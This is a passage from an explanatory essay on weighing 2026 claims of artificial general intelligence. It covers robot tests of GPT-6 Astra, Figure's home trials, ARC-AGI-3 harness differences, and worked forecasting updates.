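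In May 2026, Artem Sokolov, the founder of the British company Humanoid, went further and called his company's system true artificial general intelligence, saying it could do practically anything one can imagine, according to TV Azteca's *¿Inicio de la verdadera IA?*. The most striking evidence in the article is that a two-legged robot learned to walk in 48 hours, after the equivalent of more than 10,000 years of practice in simulation, but walking doesn't meet any definition of AGI in use.

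Investors who own part of a company benefit when others believe in it. Prospective investors have the opposite interest, and they can change what companies choose to show. ARY News' *ACE Robotics chairman says robot brains will have 'ChatGPT moment'* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that investors in Chinese robotics now care more about robots at work than about robots that dance. Universities also benefit from publicity, which helps them attract students, staff and grants.

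Suppliers also benefit from AGI claims. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that most AI runs on, declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived. Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) also quotes Gary Marcus's complaint that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus has an interest too, because a sceptic who concedes that a result is important may lose readers, as may a journalist whose headline reports only a modest improvement in a robot.

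Journalists also work fast. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* carefully corrects a misleading comparison between two AI models, which TNW admits it had included in its own launch coverage.

An incentive to make a claim is a reason to check it, but isn't evidence that the claim is false. Huang would have wanted to declare AGI whether or not it had arrived, so his declaration barely changes the odds that it has. For the same reason, statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve the most attention, such as a company's report of its robot's failures or a critic's praise for a result.

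### A procedure for checking

The steps are in this order because an early one can make the later ones unnecessary.

1. Find the primary document, which is the paper, technical report or original post, and save a copy. TNW describes how Fortune compared archived versions of one OpenAI launch post and found five changed figures. One error rate went from 4.2% to 2% within hours and later back to 4.2%.
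2. Write down the exact task, precisely enough that a stranger could set it up. Then list what people supplied, such as demonstrations, ready-made skills, hints, resets and the choice of which attempt to show.
3. Look for the number of trials, a baseline, an ablation and a repetition by outsiders. If all four are missing, there is only an announcement to weigh.
4. Ask what informed people already expected. A prediction somebody wrote down beforehand is better than a memory of having been surprised.
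5. Name the definition of AGI, then the route from the result to AGI, such as meeting part of the definition or supplying a missing ingredient. If no route makes sense, the forecast shouldn't change.
6. Put a number on the update by estimating the likelihood ratio.
7. Write down what later result would reverse the update, with a date.

People often do the sixth step first, by feeling, and then look for reasons. The last step protects against this a little, since someone who can't think of any result that would make them change their forecast back probably didn't change it because of the evidence.

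### GPT-6 Astra picks up a paintbrush

The robotics result most closely tied to AGI in the autumn of 2026 came from a language model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era". The following week, an OpenAI employee, Thijs Simonian, connected Astra to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge, according to *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026). A video of the attempt spread quickly, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reposted it.

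Brockman can't have based his remark on the video, because it didn't exist yet. People connected the two because both involved the same model, so the AGI claim made the painting seem more significant, and the painting then seemed to confirm the claim.

There is no paper on the painting. The best accounts of the exact tasks and the human help cover several separate tests. Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) explains that Astra sets where the gripper should go and ordinary software calculates how to bend the joints. Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf* describes HomeBody, a system from Stanford and Caltech in which Astra directs a humanoid in an unfamiliar kitchen. In November, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) introduced a test with a simulated humanoid. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*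 reports the scores.

| Task | Tester | What people supplied | Result for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint a bridge | An OpenAI employee | A reference picture and the brushes | A good painting after five iterations |
| Put a red block in a bowl | Robocurve, a non-profit | Software to move the joints | 19 of 20 |
| Fit a round puzzle piece into its hole | Robocurve | Software to move the joints | 2 of 20 |
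| Clear up a kitchen and fetch medicine | Stanford and Caltech | Five ready-made skills, such as grasping | Both tasks done, in one laboratory kitchen |
| Ten household and industrial tasks | Artificial Analysis | A balance controller and five practice runs per task | 46.1 out of 100, with partial credit |

Astra succeeded 95% of the time on the block task but failed nine times out of ten on the precise task. One headline for the Huxiu article wrongly attributes the 95% success rate to high-precision work.

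The baseline for the block test is Claude Fable 5.1, a model from the rival company Anthropic, which succeeded only 8 times in 20, so Astra was clearly better than another leading model. The tests also include something like an ablation. Robocurve asked Astra to stand three bottles upright, then improved the control software so that Astra could adjust the robot's speed and send several commands at once. Laurente-Ticong reports that successes rose from 5 in 10 to 10 in 10, the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, and the cost per attempt fell from about $164 to $13. The model was the same in both versions, so a robot score doesn't measure the model alone.

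Speed is a more basic limit. When Astra controlled a walking robot directly, at 50 commands a second, the robot kept going for only five seconds because Astra couldn't respond fast enough. The HomeBody robot stands still between movements while Astra generates its next action, and parts of the HomeBody video run at 14 times normal speed.

Astra's skill at controlling robots by writing code seems to have surprised people in the field, although other general models had already used the same approach. Wang's reaction is the best-known example, but press reports disagree about how much his forecast changed. TechRadar reports that in August he thought a breakthrough could take a decade, and that Astra encouraged him to say one or two years. ARY News gives his August forecast as two to three years *at the earliest*. If both reports are right, he had a wide range in mind, and his earliest date moved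 by about a year. The change from ten years to two compares the far end of his August forecast with the near end of his new one.

The result bears on the Metaculus question on general AI through its robot condition, which requires assembling a model car. Astra's planning helps with that, but the task it failed was fitting a part into a hole. If AGI is defined as mental work only, the result is weaker evidence. It only suggests that Astra's abilities extend to a kind of problem OpenAI apparently hadn't trained it on, and outsiders can't check that without seeing the training data.

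Both the successes and the failures should go into the number. Suppose, with invented figures, that a forecaster gave the Metaculus version of general AI a 40% chance by 2032. They judge the successes 1.6 times as likely if it comes by then. The failure at precise fitting, given those successes, is only 0.8 times as likely. The two together give:

0.40 / 0.60 × 1.6 × 0.8 ≈ 0.85, which is a probability of 46%

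Leaving out the puzzle piece would have given 52%. A forecaster with a mental definition who had already accounted for Astra's other abilities might use a ratio of 1.05 and go from 40% to 41%.

Continued failure at fitting parts together would reverse the first update. If general models still managed it only one time in ten at the end of 2027, on tests designed by outsiders, the forecaster should return to 40% or below. The results of the November test are mixed. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0, far above the 46.1 of the older GPT-6 Astra, so language models are getting better at this quickly. But none of the nine models got any laundry into the washing machine, and in every successful attempt to move a box onto a shelf, the robot pressed the box between its palms without closing its fingers.

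### A better experiment with a smaller claim

Figure's September test deserved more attention from anyone interested in how robots perform in unfamiliar homes. Its new model, Helix 2.5, controlled humanoids that tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) reports that Figure had collected no data in those homes, set the scoring rules beforehand, gave no credit for partial success and counted an attempt as a failure if a person had to step in for safety.

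Figure also ran an ablation, training two versions of the model on the same examples of the three chores, recorded elsewhere, but pretraining only one of them on a huge collection of recordings of people doing everyday tasks. In blind evaluations, the pretrained version succeeded 56% of the time and the other 9%. Леви, in *«Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении»*, reports 237 successes in 420 attempts for the pretrained version and a success rate of 8.3% for the other.

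This is good evidence that recordings of people can help a robot cope with new places, and people who expect machines to learn about the world from video should welcome it. The evidence is weaker because the company ran its own test, as is common, and because the robots had already trained on all three chores. The result also falls well short of Wang's proposed standard for a breakthrough, which is success at 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar places.

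Adcock called generalisation the "holy grail for robotics" but didn't mention AGI in the thread. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* notes that Figure itself cautions that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved. Ranking the month's news by the size of the claims would have put the painting, which had no trial count, ahead of 420 scored attempts.

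### The ARC-AGI-3 score

The launch did come with one number, a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. In this test, from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, an AI system plays simple turn-based games without instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all the games.

A system earns more for using fewer actions. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the rule for each level:

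score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

Because the ratio is squared, a system that needs twice as many actions as the human benchmark scores 25% on that level. An overall score of 62.7% could come from finishing every level with about 26% more actions than the benchmark. ARC Prize planned to cut systems off at five times the human number of actions, and a system that finished every level just before the cutoff would still score 4%. When the test appeared in March 2026, the best score was 0.37%, which ARC Prize later revised to 0.5%, so the models of that time were failing almost every level.

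Astra got two very different scores in September because ARC Prize ran it with two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that controls the model's inputs, tools and memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a standard harness, the same for every company, in which a model keeps only the notes it writes. Astra scored 62.7% with it. Astra scored 99.9% with the other harness, which uses OpenAI's own context management to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

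It helps to read ARC Prize's description rather than a summary. Astra could carry its notes forward from move to move, and it used them to record the rules of a game in a compact shorthand of its own. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* says that the standard test erases the model's memory after every move, which would make 62.7% look even more remarkable.

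Many news stories compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW notes that Sol's figure came from the standard harness. OpenAI had also run Sol with its own settings in July, and The Decoder reports the result in *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Model | Standard harness | OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
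| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The popular comparison runs diagonally across this table and credits the new model with a gain that came partly from better memory. Within either column, the gain is still between 50 and 65 percentage points. (The second column is less reliable, because OpenAI measured Sol's 38.3% itself. OpenAI called its post *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), but 38.3 is almost five times 7.8, so it may have used a different starting score.)

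It seems unfair to treat the 99.9% as a trick, as some critics do. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, objects to harnesses built for the benchmark. With one of those in March, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness's makers knew and 0% on one they didn't. Chollet accepts general settings that every customer can use, as long as the developer reports them and the cost. OpenAI's settings meet that standard, though OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* mentions them only in a footnote to its statement that the model "saturates" the test. The settings alone can't explain the score, since Sol had them too.

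ARC Prize did its own testing of Astra on private games and had a human baseline from about 500 members of the public. With OpenAI's settings, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. That is an easier comparison than the one The Decoder described in March, when scores were measured against the second-best of ten first-time players.

Repeating the result on other tests would be more informative, because Astra's developers had months to study the format of this one. *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, The Decoder's report on an earlier record, describes how Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July but improved much less on another researcher's private set of puzzle games. When a game combined rules in an unusual way, it did worse than its predecessor. Astra's gains also varied by test. By OpenAI's figures, it scored 61.2 on Artificial Analysis's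 broad index of AI ability, compared with 60.9 for Sol.

People who followed the test closely expected much of this. After Sol scored 7.8%, Alberto wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that models would saturate ARC-AGI-3 by the end of the year if the trend continued. Astra came a few months ahead of that. The efficiency was more of a surprise, because ARC Prize had predicted that models would still need many more actions than people even after they learned to finish the games. A result that contradicts the test-makers' own prediction deserves more weight than one that only impresses journalists.

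### What the score is worth

OpenAI called the test saturated and made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials. Brockman went further in the briefing, saying that people might later date the creation of AGI to "about this model" (Live Science, *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*). He was vague about what that meant. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, reports that Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and said it no longer had contractual consequences, as it once did under OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. Days earlier, Altman had called AGI at best "an irrelevant marketing term", according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*.

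ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It called Astra's result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games are closed worlds with fixed rules and goals. That assessment is right, since learning an unfamiliar game quickly is plausibly an ingredient of general intelligence that robots also need, but in the games, unlike in a kitchen, nothing changes while the model thinks and the same action always has the same effect.

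The AGI claim was overstated, but dismissing the result because of the harness or Brockman's exaggeration was as bad a mistake as believing him. The result was still one of the largest of the year. The best score on the standard harness rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months.

Suppose a forecaster who defines AGI by mental work gave it a 40% chance by 2035 and had not followed the test since March. They might think a score above 60% by September was twice as likely if AGI arrives by 2035 as if it doesn't, and should then raise their estimate to 57%. Another forecaster also began at 40% but had read Alberto in July and largely expected the score. They might think it was only 1.2 times as likely, and should move to 44%. These numbers are invented, but the first forecaster's larger update would partly reflect six months of missed news.

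Both should also record what would change their minds. If models as good as Astra dropped to 10% on new private games that combined rules in unfamiliar ways, they should reverse most of their update, because the skill would be specific to this kind of puzzle. If Astra learned an unfamiliar accounting program in as few steps as a bookkeeper, they should update further.
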